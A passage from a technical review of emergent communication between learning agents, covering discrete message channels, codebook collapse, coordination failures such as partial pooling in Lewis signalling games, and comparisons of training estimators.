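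4. It multiplies the whole numbers by the step size again and passes them to the receiver.

With ten allowed values the step is 0.1, so 0.437 becomes 4.37, then 4, and arrives as 0.4. Each rounded number is a symbol from a vocabulary of ten. The number of possible messages is

capacity = (number of allowed values)^(length of the list)

The researchers tried rounding only after training, and rounding throughout training with a straight-through gradient, which treats the rounding as if it left the number unchanged. Accuracy was almost the same either way. With ten values, rounding to the nearest one moves a number by at most 0.05, so the switch from real numbers to rounded ones barely affects the receiver. The straight-through bias should also be small, because the slope of the loss rarely changes much over such a short distance. *VQEL* criticises the method for training on one kind of message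 and testing on another, but this applies only to the version that rounds after training.

Carmeli and colleagues tested four discrimination games. The table shows how often, in per cent, the receiver found the target with the largest number of candidates in each game. In the first two result columns, the message is a single list of 100 numbers, either real numbers or numbers each rounded to one of ten values.

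| Game | Candidates | Real numbers | Rounded | Gumbel-softmax, one symbol | Gumbel-softmax, six symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with four attributes | 10,000 | 99.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Photographs | 100 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Bank customers' questions | 77 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Topics of those questions | 77 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 25.8 | 46.0 |

In the object game, the rounding sender used 1,000 different messages for 1,000 test objects. The sender with one Gumbel-softmax symbol used 58.

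### How much of the gap is capacity

One channel carried a list of 100 numbers with ten possible values each, which allows 10^100 messages, while the other carried one symbol from a vocabulary of 100, which allows only 100. With 1,000 candidates, even an ideal code for the smaller channel would leave about ten candidates sharing each message, so the receiver could be right about 10 per cent of the time at best. The trained agents were right 3.6 per cent of the time. Most of their errors were therefore unavoidable, although they also used the channel's capacity poorly.

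Six Gumbel-softmax symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow a million messages, more than enough for 10,000 objects. The sender used 948 different messages for the 1,000 test objects, so nearly every object had its own message. The receiver still found the target only 44 per cent of the time among 1,000 candidates and 15 per cent among 10,000. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this failure, which capacity cannot explain, to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages. Their Gumbel-softmax agents also trained on blends of symbols and switched to discrete symbols for the test, which can cause errors in a recurrent receiver. The straight-through version did worse when they tried it.

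The topic game is a fairer test, because naming every topic takes 77 messages and even the single-symbol channel allows 100. The Gumbel-softmax sender used only 20 of those 100, enough to identify about 20 of the 77 topics, or 26 per cent, which is almost exactly the accuracy it reached. Rounding messages to lists of ten bits, which allow 1,024 messages, gave 91 per cent accuracy.

*CtD*, a later study by the same researchers, compared the methods with vocabularies of more similar size, such as 50 symbols for Gumbel-softmax and 64 for rounding. When a single symbol had to convey one concept, such as a colour, rounding was more accurate on all five datasets. On synthetic objects it scored 82 per cent, against 35 for Gumbel-softmax. When the message had to combine several concepts, Gumbel-softmax was more accurate on the synthetic objects (99 per cent to 93) and on pairs of digits (36 to 29),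 while rounding was more accurate on coloured shapes, photographs and pictures of QR codes. Rounding seems to help a sender use its whole vocabulary, but much of its large margin in the 2022 study came from a wider channel.

A rounded list is also less like a sentence than the word "discrete" suggests. The receiver reads the entries as numbers, so 0.4 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and a list of 100 of them is a low-precision copy of the sender's internal state. Carmeli and colleagues point out that a discrimination game with real-valued messages has a trivial solution if both agents encode objects the same way. The sender transmits its encoding of the target, and the receiver looks for the candidate with the same encoding. Rounding to ten values barely affects this solution. In the object game, even binary entries worked almost perfectly once the list had 50 of them, enough for about 10^15 messages.

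Like DIAL, rounding requires the receiver's gradients to reach the sender during training. It has no noise level or temperature to set, and Carmeli and colleagues report that it needed much less tuning than Gumbel-softmax.

### Codebooks and why they collapse

Vector quantisation learns the allowed values instead of fixing them in advance, as rounding does. The sender has a codebook, a table of K lists of numbers called code vectors. Its network produces a list z of the same length as a code vector, and the program replaces z with the nearest code vector, as *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the network produces (0.7, 0.2), the squared distances are 0.13 and 1.13, so the sender uses the first code vector. A sender that only needs to transmit the code vector's position in the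 table can do so with log₂ K bits.

Choosing the nearest vector is another step function, so training again uses a straight-through gradient. It computes the slope of the loss at the code vector and applies it to z unchanged. This is more accurate when z lies close to the code vector, and an extra loss keeps them together:

codebook loss = |frozen(z) − code vector|² + β × |z − frozen(code vector)|²

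"Frozen" again means that the software treats the quantity as a plain number. The first term moves the code vector towards the sender's output, and the second, called the commitment loss, moves the output towards the code vector. The weight β balances the two. Many programs drop the first term and instead set each code vector to a moving average of the outputs assigned to it. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) does this for agents that share observations, and reports that the agents' symbols fell into groups such as target discoveries and obstacle warnings.

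The main danger is codebook collapse, which Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, define as a large fraction of the code vectors remaining unused during training. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) traces the problem to the choice of the nearest vector. A code vector that is never the nearest to any output gets no update, so the starting positions matter a great deal. *NSVQ* (2026) adds that the outputs keep drifting as the network learns, which leaves the unused vectors further behind. Large codebooks are especially prone to collapse. In a signalling game, collapse shrinks the working vocabulary, and the sender may have to use one symbol for several states.

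In *CtD*, agents had to communicate which of ten digits they saw. With a codebook of 15 vectors, the sender ended up using only four, and accuracy was 34 per cent. Codebooks of 10 and 20 both gave 99.9 per cent, so the failure came from an unlucky start, not the size of the codebook.

The usual remedy for unused code vectors is to move them to where the sender currently produces outputs. With a codebook of 15, this raised accuracy to 100 per cent, but it also revived code vectors that the agents did not need, which became synonyms. About 16 per cent of messages used a second word for a digit that already had one, and 34 per cent did with a codebook of 20. Lu and colleagues instead let unused code vectors follow the drift of the outputs, or pass the whole codebook through a small network so that every vector moves at once. Both methods brought almost the entire codebook into use on a collection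 of face photographs.

### Inventing a code alone

Even with a codebook, gradients can't pass between agents that exchange only symbols. *VQEL* therefore has the sender develop its code through self-play before it communicates with the receiver. Each agent has one part that writes messages and another that reads them. During self-play, the agent describes an object to itself in code vectors, then has to pick that object out from distractors. Because the message stays inside one agent, the straight-through gradient can run through the whole loop.

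Then the agents play together, and the sender transmits only the position of each code vector in its table. They train with the hybrid estimator, and the sender's reward is the negative of the receiver's loss. The sender therefore needs a score from the receiver but no gradients, so *VQEL* requires the least access to the other agent of all the codebook methods.

The researchers tested messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, with 100 candidates. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

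| Method | Objects | Coloured shapes | Sprites | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 78 | 82 | 81 | 90 |
| REINFORCE | 51 | 86 | 88 | 93 |
| Codebook without self-play | 28 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| Codebook, sender's self-play | 86 | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| Codebook, self-play by both | 90 | 91 | 92 | 94 |

All the methods trained for 100 passes through the data, and *VQEL* split its passes equally between self-play and joint play. Self-play greatly improved results on the objects, which the agents receive as lists of ones and zeros with no gradual similarity between them. On the pictures it added three to five percentage points. The Gumbel-softmax sender did not improve when given the same period of self-play, so pretraining alone does not explain the result.

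Most of the learning happened before the agents interacted. When the researchers froze the sender after self-play, accuracy was 85 per cent on the objects, and letting REINFORCE adjust the sender raised it by just one point. In this version, the second agent mainly learns a language that the first has already finished. That avoids much of the difficulty of inventing a code together, but it also makes the experiment less informative about how two agents might do so. The version in which both agents start with their own codes is more informative on this point, and it performed about as well or better.

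The margins over REINFORCE on the pictures are small enough to depend on details. The sender's update, as given in *VQEL*, multiplies the score by the whole reward and subtracts no baseline, so a better score-function sender might close some of the gap. When the researchers compared vectors by ordinary distance instead of direction, *VQEL*'s accuracy on the sprites fell from 93 to 87 per cent, just below REINFORCE.

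### Learning single words first

*CtD*, short for "composition through decomposition", uses a codebook to obtain a compositional code. In the first stage, the sender sees 20 pictures that share one concept, such as blue things of different shapes. It averages its encodings of them and sends the code vector nearest to that average. Features that vary between the pictures tend to cancel out, which leaves the shared one. In the second stage, the pictures share several concepts, such as "blue" and "triangle", and the sender sends several code vectors, again those nearest to the average. The test phrases are combinations that never occurred in training.

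The table gives the accuracy on these new combinations, in per cent, when the receiver had to find the target among 20 distractors.

| Dataset | No first stage | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects, five concepts | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Coloured shapes, four concepts | 26 | 81 | 99 |
| Pairs of digits | 41 | 89 | 81 |
| QR codes, five concepts | 98 | 48 | 95 |

On the synthetic objects, agents that had only ever named single concepts could immediately combine the names correctly, and each code vector corresponded to exactly one of the 50 concepts. The QR codes held the same information, but changing one concept altered the picture in many places. On these, the agents reached high accuracy whether or not they had first been trained to name single concepts, and their symbols did not correspond to concepts. For example, changing one word of the description from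 "ceramic" to "leather" changed all five symbols in the message.

Gumbel-softmax agents also succeeded at the task without developing much structure in their messages. They found 99 per cent of the synthetic objects without a first stage, but the best one-to-one pairing of their symbols with concepts accounted for only 23 per cent of the symbols' use. Solving the gradient problem can therefore produce a very successful code with almost no compositional structure.

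The compositional code in *CtD* depends on a lot of help from the researcher. Someone has to group the pictures by shared concept, so the researcher must already know the concepts that the agents are supposed to discover. When the sender saw one picture per round in the first stage instead of several, the correspondence between symbols and concepts became nearly random. *CtD* also sets the codebook size to the number of concepts and the message length to the number of concepts in each phrase. Its sender transmits the full code vector, whereas the sender in *VQEL* transmits only the vector's position in the codebook. The position would be enough if the receiver had a copy of the codebook, but *CtD* leaves that to future work.

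### Shared random numbers

The straight-through gradients used for rounding and codebooks are biased. In *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (2020), Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues removed the bias by giving both agents the same random numbers. Engineers call the underlying technique subtractive dithering.

Suppose the sender has to transmit a number z between 0 and 1 and has four symbols, which stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Both agents use the same random number r, drawn uniformly from −0.125 to 0.125. The sender adds r to z, rounds to the nearest of these four values and sends its symbol. The receiver looks up the symbol's value and subtracts r. If z is 0.40 and r is 0.07, the sum is 0.47, so the sender sends the symbol for 0.5 and the receiver recovers 0.43.

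For a fixed r, this is still a step function. Raising z from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves the receiver with 0.43. Over many draws, however, the number it recovers is spread evenly from 0.275 to 0.525, and if z rises by 0.01 the whole range shifts by 0.01. Except at the ends of the scale, where the first symbol also has to serve for values near 1, the result behaves exactly like

received number = z + error

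where the error has the same distribution whatever z is. The slope with respect to z is 1. Backpropagation can use that slope at the number the receiver recovered, and the average over many rounds is the true gradient.

With this method, the sender in the one-bit example can choose z = 0.45, and the receiver recovers a number within 0.25 of it. If the loss is the squared distance of that number from 0.45, it averages about 0.02, compared with 0.2025 for the best policy when the loss depends on the bit itself. The gradient is exact because the receiver now acts on a number instead of a symbol. A symbol also no longer has a fixed meaning. When z is 0.40, the sender transmits the symbol for 0.5 in 60 per cent of rounds and the symbol for 0.25 in the rest, depending on r. This is not a drawback for robots, but it makes the symbols a poor model of words.

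Freed and colleagues extended the method to channels that corrupt symbols in unknown ways. If a channel damages some symbols more than others, the error depends on the message, so the slope is unknown. To solve this, the sender randomly reshuffles the symbols before transmission and the receiver undoes the reshuffling, which both agents know and which changes every time. Each intended symbol is then damaged equally often. Freed and colleagues also arranged the values around a circle, which removes the jump at the ends of the scale.

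Randomised encoding was tested on two simulated robots in a ten-by-ten grid. In the first task, each robot knew its partner's goal but not its own. The robots could send 40 bits per step, as ten numbers with 16 possible values each. With randomised encoding, they learned nearly as fast as robots with unlimited real-valued messages and far faster than robots that chose the 40 bits by reinforcement learning. When the channel flipped 10 per cent of zeros and 5 per cent of ones, the robots using randomised encoding still learned the task, though more slowly and less well, while those that chose the bits by reinforcement learning failed completely.

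In the second task, each robot could see a goal only from an adjacent cell, so the pair had to search together. Randomised encoding did better than silence or reinforcement learning, but it got stuck at a worse solution than real-valued messages reached. Freed and colleagues suggest that 16 values may have been too few, making the error too large. With a noisy channel, neither discrete method learned reliably. Even with an unbiased gradient, the error adds variance and the agents can settle on a poor joint policy.

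The method assumes synchronised random number generators and central training. The researchers also used the same weights for both robots, and the network that estimated future rewards during training could see the whole grid. They propose relaxing the need for central training by sending the receiver's gradients back over the same discrete channel, encoded in the same randomised way. If the channel ran in both directions, the robots could then learn under the conditions in which they would later work.

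## Two agents learning at once

An accurate gradient shows each agent how to improve if its partner stays the same, but a new code requires both to change. A sender gains nothing by sending different symbols for different states if the receiver ignores them, and a receiver gains nothing by reacting to symbols that the sender chooses at random. The smallest version of Lewis's game shows that this coordination problem remains even when both agents have the exact gradient.

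### The flat point where training begins

Suppose there are two equally likely states, two symbols, A and B, and two acts. The sender sends A with probability a₁ in state 1 and a₂ in state 2. The receiver chooses act 1 with probability b₁ after A and b₂ after B. Let

x = a₁ − a₂ and y = b₁ − b₂

Here x is the difference the state makes to the symbol, and y is the difference the symbol makes to the act. In state 1 the pair succeeds with probability a₁b₁ + (1 − a₁)b₂, which equals b₂ + a₁y. In state 2 the other act is correct, and the probability is 1 − b₂ − a₂y. The average is

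success = 1/2 + xy/2

The two perfect codes are x = y = 1 and x = y = −1. The slope of success is y/2 with respect to x and x/2 with respect to y. If the sender's symbols don't depend on the state and the receiver's acts don't depend on the symbol (x = y = 0), both slopes are zero, and neither agent can improve success by changing alone. This point is a saddle, because success rises if x and y move away from zero in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions.

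An untrained pair usually starts near the saddle, where the slopes are small. If x and y are the weights and the learning rate is 0.1, each step adds 0.05y to x and 0.05x to y, so x + y grows by 5 per cent per step. From x = y = 0.01, both reach 0.5 after about 80 steps. From x = y = 0.0001, they take about 175. With the exact gradient, the pair therefore escapes the saddle, though slowly at first. Sampled gradients make the start much harder. At y = 0.02, a sender that scores 1 or 0 needs about 2,500 rounds in each state before the noise in its score-function estimate falls to the size of the gradient, even with a baseline.

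The two agents may also start with opposite conventions, say x = 0.1 and y = −0.08. The sender's slope is then negative, so it lowers x, while the receiver raises y to match the sender. After about 22 steps, when x has fallen to about 0.06, y passes zero, the sender's slope becomes positive, and the sender starts to raise x again. This is a simple case of non-stationarity, where the best direction for one agent changes because the other is learning. Averaging over more rounds would not have helped the sender, since its slope was already exact. With sampled gradients, non-stationarity also makes old evidence misleading. For example, a sender may have given up a symbol because of how the receiver read it a thousand rounds ago, even if the receiver would read it differently now.

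### When random messages become stable

Entropy regularisation can stop the agents from leaving the flat point. If both agents get an added reward of λ times the entropy of their choices, the slope for x near the flat point becomes y/2 − λx, and the slope for y becomes x/2 − λy. The sum x + y then grows only if λ is below 1/2. The same calculation for N equally likely states and N symbols gives a limit of 1/N. With 100 states and 100 symbols, a λ above 0.01 pulls a nearly random pair back to complete randomness.

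Unequally likely states can have the same effect without any entropy reward. Suppose state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time. A receiver that always chooses act 1 succeeds in 90 per cent of rounds. If the sender becomes slightly informative, sending B with probability 0.6 in state 2 and 0.4 in state 1, the probability of state 2 after B is still only 0.06/0.42, or 14 per cent. The receiver should therefore still choose act 1, and the sender gets no extra reward for being informative. To change the receiver's best act, the sender would have to be at least nine times as likely to send B in state 2 as in state 1.

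Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that if there is a single best policy without communication, a receiver should ignore any sender whose messages are close enough to random. Their agents often failed to use the channel at all, but those that began to use it found at least a locally good code.

### Whether real-valued messages avoid the problem

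A continuous channel also has a saddle point. Let the state s be 1 or −1, and let the sender transmit the number w·s. The receiver multiplies it by v to estimate s, and the loss is (1 − vw)². The slopes of the loss in v and w are both zero at v = w = 0, as in the discrete game.

But an untrained network doesn't start there, because its random weights already turn different inputs into different lists of numbers. Without noise, the receiver can read even a small difference. If w is 0.01, it can recover the state perfectly by setting v to 100. In the discrete game, a symbol carries only about 0.00007 bits when x = 0.01, and no receiver can extract more. With a continuous channel, the receiver can learn to read the sender's untrained messages, and its reaction then gives the sender a useful gradient. Starting w and v with opposite signs does little harm either. From w = 1 and v = −0.5, with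 a learning rate of 0.1, v becomes positive on the third step.

Real-valued messages remove most of the difficulty of starting to learn, as long as the sender adds little noise. But they don't guarantee a good code, since the sender can still learn to send nearly the same message for two different states.

### A stable code that confuses two states

With three states, a pair can settle on a code that works only partly. Suppose the states are equally likely and the agents behave as follows:

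| State | Symbol sent | Act chosen | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 1 or 2, equally often | 1/2 |
| 3 | B or C, equally often | 3 | 1 |

The overall success rate is 2/3. States 1 and 2 share a symbol while state 3 has two, so moving C from state 3 to state 2 would make the code perfect. Neither agent can gain by making its half of that change alone. If the sender tries C in state 2, the receiver chooses act 3 and the round fails, whereas A would have succeeded half the time. If the receiver tries act 2 after C, the round fails because the state is always 3. After A, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so every mixture of acts 1 and 2 does equally well. Game theorists call this arrangement a partial pooling equilibrium.

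Random exploration doesn't easily fix this. Suppose each agent tries its half of the change 5 per cent of the time. In state 2, sending C then succeeds in 5 per cent of cases, while sending A succeeds in about 50 per cent. The sender learns to avoid C because the receiver misreads it, even though C is the symbol it should use. In this joint exploration problem, an agent can discover a useful change only if its partner happens to try the matching one in the same round.

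The agents can escape because parts of the code can drift without affecting success. In state 3 the sender does equally well with any mixture of B and C, so small random changes may lead it to stop using C. The receiver's response to C then no longer affects success, so that response can drift too. If the receiver comes to choose act 2 after C more than half the time, the sender gains by sending C in state 2. From there both agents' gradients lead to the perfect code.

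In a neural network, a softmax sender never gives C a probability of exactly zero, and each rare use of C in state 3 pushes the receiver back towards act 3. But the receiver uses the same weights for many symbols, so training on A and B can also change how it responds to C.

### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest results concern learners much simpler than networks. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses agents that learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for symbols, and the receiver has an urn for each symbol, filled with balls that stand for acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The agents act on the balls they draw and then put them back. After a success, each agent also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

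For two equally likely states, they proved that the success rate approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, and that each of the two perfect codes emerges half the time. The uninformative codes form a surface of flat points, but this surface is unstable because the random draws always make the symbol depend slightly on the state, and any such dependence tends to grow. The urns also have an advantage over networks because both agents add balls after the same successes. Their urns therefore hold matching counts, and x and y always have the same sign, whereas two networks with separate random weights may start with opposite conventions.

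This guarantee does not extend far. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues with two unequally likely states, the receiver sometimes learned to ignore the symbol and always choose the act for the likelier state. With three states, some runs appeared to approach partial pooling, but learning was so slow that the researchers could not tell whether the runs would stay there.

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied the same urns with any number of symbols and equally likely states. They drew a line between each state and every symbol that the sender keeps using for it, which divides the states and symbols into separate groups. They proved that learning can end, with positive probability, in any pattern where every state and symbol has a line and each group contains just one state or just one symbol. The success rate of such a code is the number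 of groups divided by the number of states. The three-state example has two groups, so it succeeds 2/3 of the time. With ten states and ten symbols, the worst such code uses one symbol for nine states and the other nine symbols for the tenth state, and succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't show how often such bad codes occur.

Evolutionary models give similar results. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) review work on the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads through a large population if it does better than average. Huttegger had shown that with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. If the states are not equally likely, or if there are more than two, a substantial region of starting points does not lead to one. Pawlowitsch had shown that partial pooling codes are neutrally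 stable, meaning that rival strategies can do equally well against them but cannot displace them by doing better.

Randomness can undermine these partial codes. In the three-state game, adding a small rate of mutation replaces each continuous family of partial pooling codes with at least one unstable resting point nearby. Small populations also have an advantage, because a rare strategy can become dominant by chance. In a small-population model with weak selection, Pawlowitsch found that only perfect codes ensure that no mutant is more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone. However, Huttegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of mutation may depend on its rate.

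Changing the learning rule can eliminate partial pooling. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, attributes the problem to the sender consulting only the urn for the current state, so nothing discourages it from using a symbol that it already uses for another state. In Shearer's rule, each symbol has an urn filled with balls for states. The sender goes through the symbols in a fixed order, draws a ball from each urn, and sends the first symbol whose ball matches the current state. If none matches, it stays silent. Once a symbol's urn is full of balls for state 1, the sender will rarely use that symbol for state 2. The receiver chooses acts by a similar procedure.

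Shearer proved that this rule reaches a perfect code with probability 1 in every game with equal numbers of states and symbols, however likely each state is, but it can take a long time. In a simulation with five states, one of which occurred in 1.3 per cent of rounds, 99.1 per cent of runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent after ten million rounds. A softmax sender has the weakness Shearer identified, because its probabilities add up to 1 across the symbols for each state and nothing makes states compete for a symbol.

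Work on gradient methods mostly concerns behavior near an equilibrium. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied a wider class of games, in which the players' interests may differ. They proved that certain gradient-based methods, if started close enough, converge to any strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by changing its choice) that has a separate signal for each state. In experiments with two states, these methods and PPO also converged reliably when such an equilibrium was the only one, but mostly failed to converge when the only equilibrium required random choices.

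Partial pooling in Lewis's game isn't a strict equilibrium either, since the sender can use B or C in state 3 without lowering the reward. Networks may still stay there, because the agents share one reward, the codes that differ only in this choice are all equally good, and the gradient is zero across all of them. The result of Sahitaj and colleagues does explain why a perfect code is stable once the agents have nearly found it.

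### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues tried to solve the starting problem by giving each agent a reason to use the channel before its partner does. Their sender gets an extra reward for positive signalling, which means sending different messages in different situations. The reward rises with the entropy of the sender's messages pooled across all situations, which encourages the sender to use many symbols. It falls as the entropy within each situation moves away from a target, typically half the maximum.

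A first attempt to make the message as predictable as possible in each situation led to poor codes. A sender that almost always picks one symbol has to go through a stage of choosing nearly at random before it can switch to another, so rewarding predictability locks in whichever code emerges first.

In the three-state example, this kind of reward directly opposes partial pooling. The sender's symbol carries 0.92 bits about the state, compared with 1.58 for a perfect code, so the reward pushes the sender to separate states 1 and 2 even while the receiver misreads the new symbol. The reward also introduces competition between states, which a softmax sender lacks.

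The receiver gets a matching reward for positive listening. The program runs the receiver a second time with the messages blanked out, and the reward grows with the difference between the two sets of act probabilities. Most ways of reacting to a meaningless message are useless or harmful, but any reaction gives the sender something to learn from.

In the first test, each agent saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two. The sender could use 20 symbols, and both agents learned with REINFORCE. The second test was a treasure hunt in a maze with four tunnels. One agent could easily find the treasure but not reach it, while the other could reach it but needed a long search to find it. The first agent could send one of five symbols at each step. The table covers 50 runs per setting. A run counts as communicating if its reward was clearly higher than agents could get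 without the channel.

| Additional reward | Digits: runs that communicated | Treasure: runs that communicated | Treasure: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The digits game gives good evidence for how the rewards work. During training, the researchers regularly calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel given its partner's current behaviour. With positive listening, the sender's potential gain rose first and the receiver's followed. With positive signalling, the order was reversed. Each reward made learning easier for the rewarded agent's partner, as intended. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver did not lead to communication in any run. For a given receiver, the most influential message may be the same whatever the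 sender has seen.

The rewards helped agents start communicating but did not ensure they found the best code. In a typical treasure run with both rewards, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so when it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three. The partner used the messages. When the researchers replaced them with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101.

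*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (Villanger and Bojesen, 2023) adapts positive signalling to real-valued messages. The program compares the messages in a batch and penalises any two that are too close together, so the messages spread out. Villanger and Bojesen tested it in a version of the board game Mastermind, where the sender knows a sequence of three letters from a three-letter alphabet and guides the receiver's guesses. The best possible score is about 0.11 without messages and 1 with them. The table gives the average score of the best batches over 30 runs.

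| Messages | Task reward only | Signalling reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued, gradients pass between agents | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Real-valued, no gradients between agents | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Discrete, no gradients between agents | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

With only the task reward, passing gradients from the receiver to the sender made no difference, although it helped once the messages had to spread out. The missing gradient was therefore not the main obstacle, at least in this game. Real-valued messages did better than discrete ones but still fell well short of the maximum. The partial pooling problem may also arise in a continuous channel. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that a sender trained on the task reward alone can get stuck using one message for two states, because most attempts to change it lower the score.

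Used alone, the signalling reward worked best when gradients could pass through the channel and a single message could hold all the information. When a message is too small to hold everything, the sender has to choose what to leave out, and it can learn what matters only from the task reward.

### Codes that fail on new inputs

Even a pair that communicates perfectly in training may have learned a code that works only for the inputs it has practised on. In a reconstruction game with a logarithmic loss, the expected loss has two parts:

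expected loss = ambiguity of the messages + receiver's mismatch

The ambiguity is the uncertainty about the input that remains even when the receiver's probabilities match the sender's code exactly. The mismatch is the additional loss when they don't match. Suppose the sender uses message A equally often for states 1 and 2. After A, a receiver that matches the code gives each state a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. A receiver that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, so the mismatch is 0.51.

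Mathieu Rita and co-authors used this division in 2022 to analyse overfitting in Lewis games. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. The receiver can reduce the mismatch to almost nothing by memorising which message goes with which training input, and the sender then adapts to what the receiver has memorised, a process called co-adaptation. When the researchers limited overfitting in the mismatch part, the codes became more compositional and worked better on new inputs.

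In their later survey, Rita and colleagues describe an overfitted code as one in which every concept has its own string of symbols, with no structure. Learning these strings doesn't help the receiver understand messages about new concepts. They recommend keeping some inputs out of training and stopping when the loss on them begins to rise.

### Codes that fail with strangers

A perfect code can also be useless with another partner. Suppose two pairs train separately on N states and each settles on a random perfect code. On average, the two codes agree on one state. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other therefore succeed in an average of one round out of N, which is no better than guessing.

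Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication*, tested whether agents could communicate with partners they hadn't trained with, using three objects and five symbols. Each game begins with a naming phase, in which a teacher and a student both see every object and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then sees one object that the student can't see and sends a symbol for it. The student could learn the teacher's code from the naming phase, but agents trained in the usual way didn't need to, because the code was already in their weights. They played perfectly with their own partners but scored 0.39 with new ones, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing.

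The researchers tried two ways of making a fixed code unreliable in training:

- Message mutation randomly replaces some of the teacher's symbols during the naming phase with symbols it has not yet used. The teacher has to notice the change and use the new symbol later.
- Channel permutation relabels all the symbols at random at the start of each game and keeps the new labels until the end.

Success with strangers rose to 0.98 with a mutation rate of 30 per cent, compared with 0.96 with permutation. The mutation agents also had a different loss, which rewarded them for following the code from the naming phase, but that loss was not enough without mutation. At a mutation rate of 100 per cent, success was only 0.49, because the program already supplied a different symbol for every object and the teacher never learned to do so itself.

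Permutation needed more training and more carefully chosen settings, but no special loss. It taught only the student to pick up a new code within a game. The teacher kept its own fixed code and ignored any other that the naming phase established. Both methods depend on a naming phase, and three objects are too few to show whether they would work with a large vocabulary.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes a way for a receiver to work with unfamiliar senders without changing the channel. In its example, a sender reports one of four numbers with one of four signals, so there are 24 possible perfect codes. The receiver infers from the sender's behaviour which group of known partners the sender most resembles, then switches to a policy trained for that group. This worked better than choosing a policy at random or training a single receiver for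 every sender, which becomes harder as the senders become more varied.

### Larger populations

Evidence is mixed on whether training many agents together prevents private codes by requiring each agent to understand several others. Rita and colleagues review several studies, including the 2022 experiments by Chaabouni and co-authors, which scaled the discrimination game up to 1,000 distractors. In these studies, simply adding agents did not produce the more regular languages associated with larger human communities, and some populations didn't even settle on a shared code. Rita and co-authors did reproduce the human pattern in 2022 when they made some agents learn faster than others.

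A population can communicate successfully without sharing a code, because a receiver with enough capacity may learn a separate dialect for each sender. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore measure coherence as well as success. Coherence is the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. They train populations of ten agents for two million interactions, and each agent updates its weights after every interaction it takes part in.

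Very small populations can reach a shared code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents used an average of 4.9 symbols after 100 episodes, and the receiver's interpretation matched the sender's intended meaning 56 per cent of the time. After 5,000 episodes, the figures were 2.3 symbols and 94 per cent. When a fourth agent joined, the group recovered its near-perfect performance.

A code shared within one group still doesn't help that group talk to another. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that larger populations improve understanding between groups that trained separately, but its agents communicate through sketches. A sketch can resemble what it depicts, which gives separate groups a reason to arrive at similar drawings. Arbitrary symbols don't resemble what they stand for, so two groups that never meet are unlikely to choose the same code, however large they are.

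## How the training methods compare

How well an estimator trains two agents depends on more than its noise and bias, because the agents also have to coordinate. Several studies have therefore trained similar agents on the same game with different methods. The best method depends on the length of the messages, the size of the vocabulary and the kind of input. In some of these studies, the methods also differed in their loss or tuning, which makes the results harder to interpret.

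### Long messages about photographs

Havrylov and Titov compared the score-function estimator with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. They trained their agents on more than 74,000 photographs of everyday scenes and tested them on more than 40,000 others. The vocabulary had 10,000 symbols. Each round had 127 distractors, so guessing would succeed in 0.8 per cent of rounds.

Both versions used the same graded loss, which penalises every distractor that matches the message nearly as well as the target does, and both trained the receiver by backpropagation. The version Havrylov and Titov call REINFORCE is therefore a hybrid estimator, and it differs from the other mainly in how the sender gets its gradient.

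With messages of several symbols, the straight-through agents communicated more successfully than the REINFORCE agents, which usually needed about five times as many updates to converge. The straight-through agents also needed fewer updates as the maximum message length increased. This surprised Havrylov and Titov, because the sender then has far more possible messages to search. A likely reason is that each extra position gives the sender another place to mark a difference, and the sender can learn how to use it from the gradients passed back through the receiver. With REINFORCE, each extra position also adds noise to the single score that all the positions share, and training time showed no clear relation to length.

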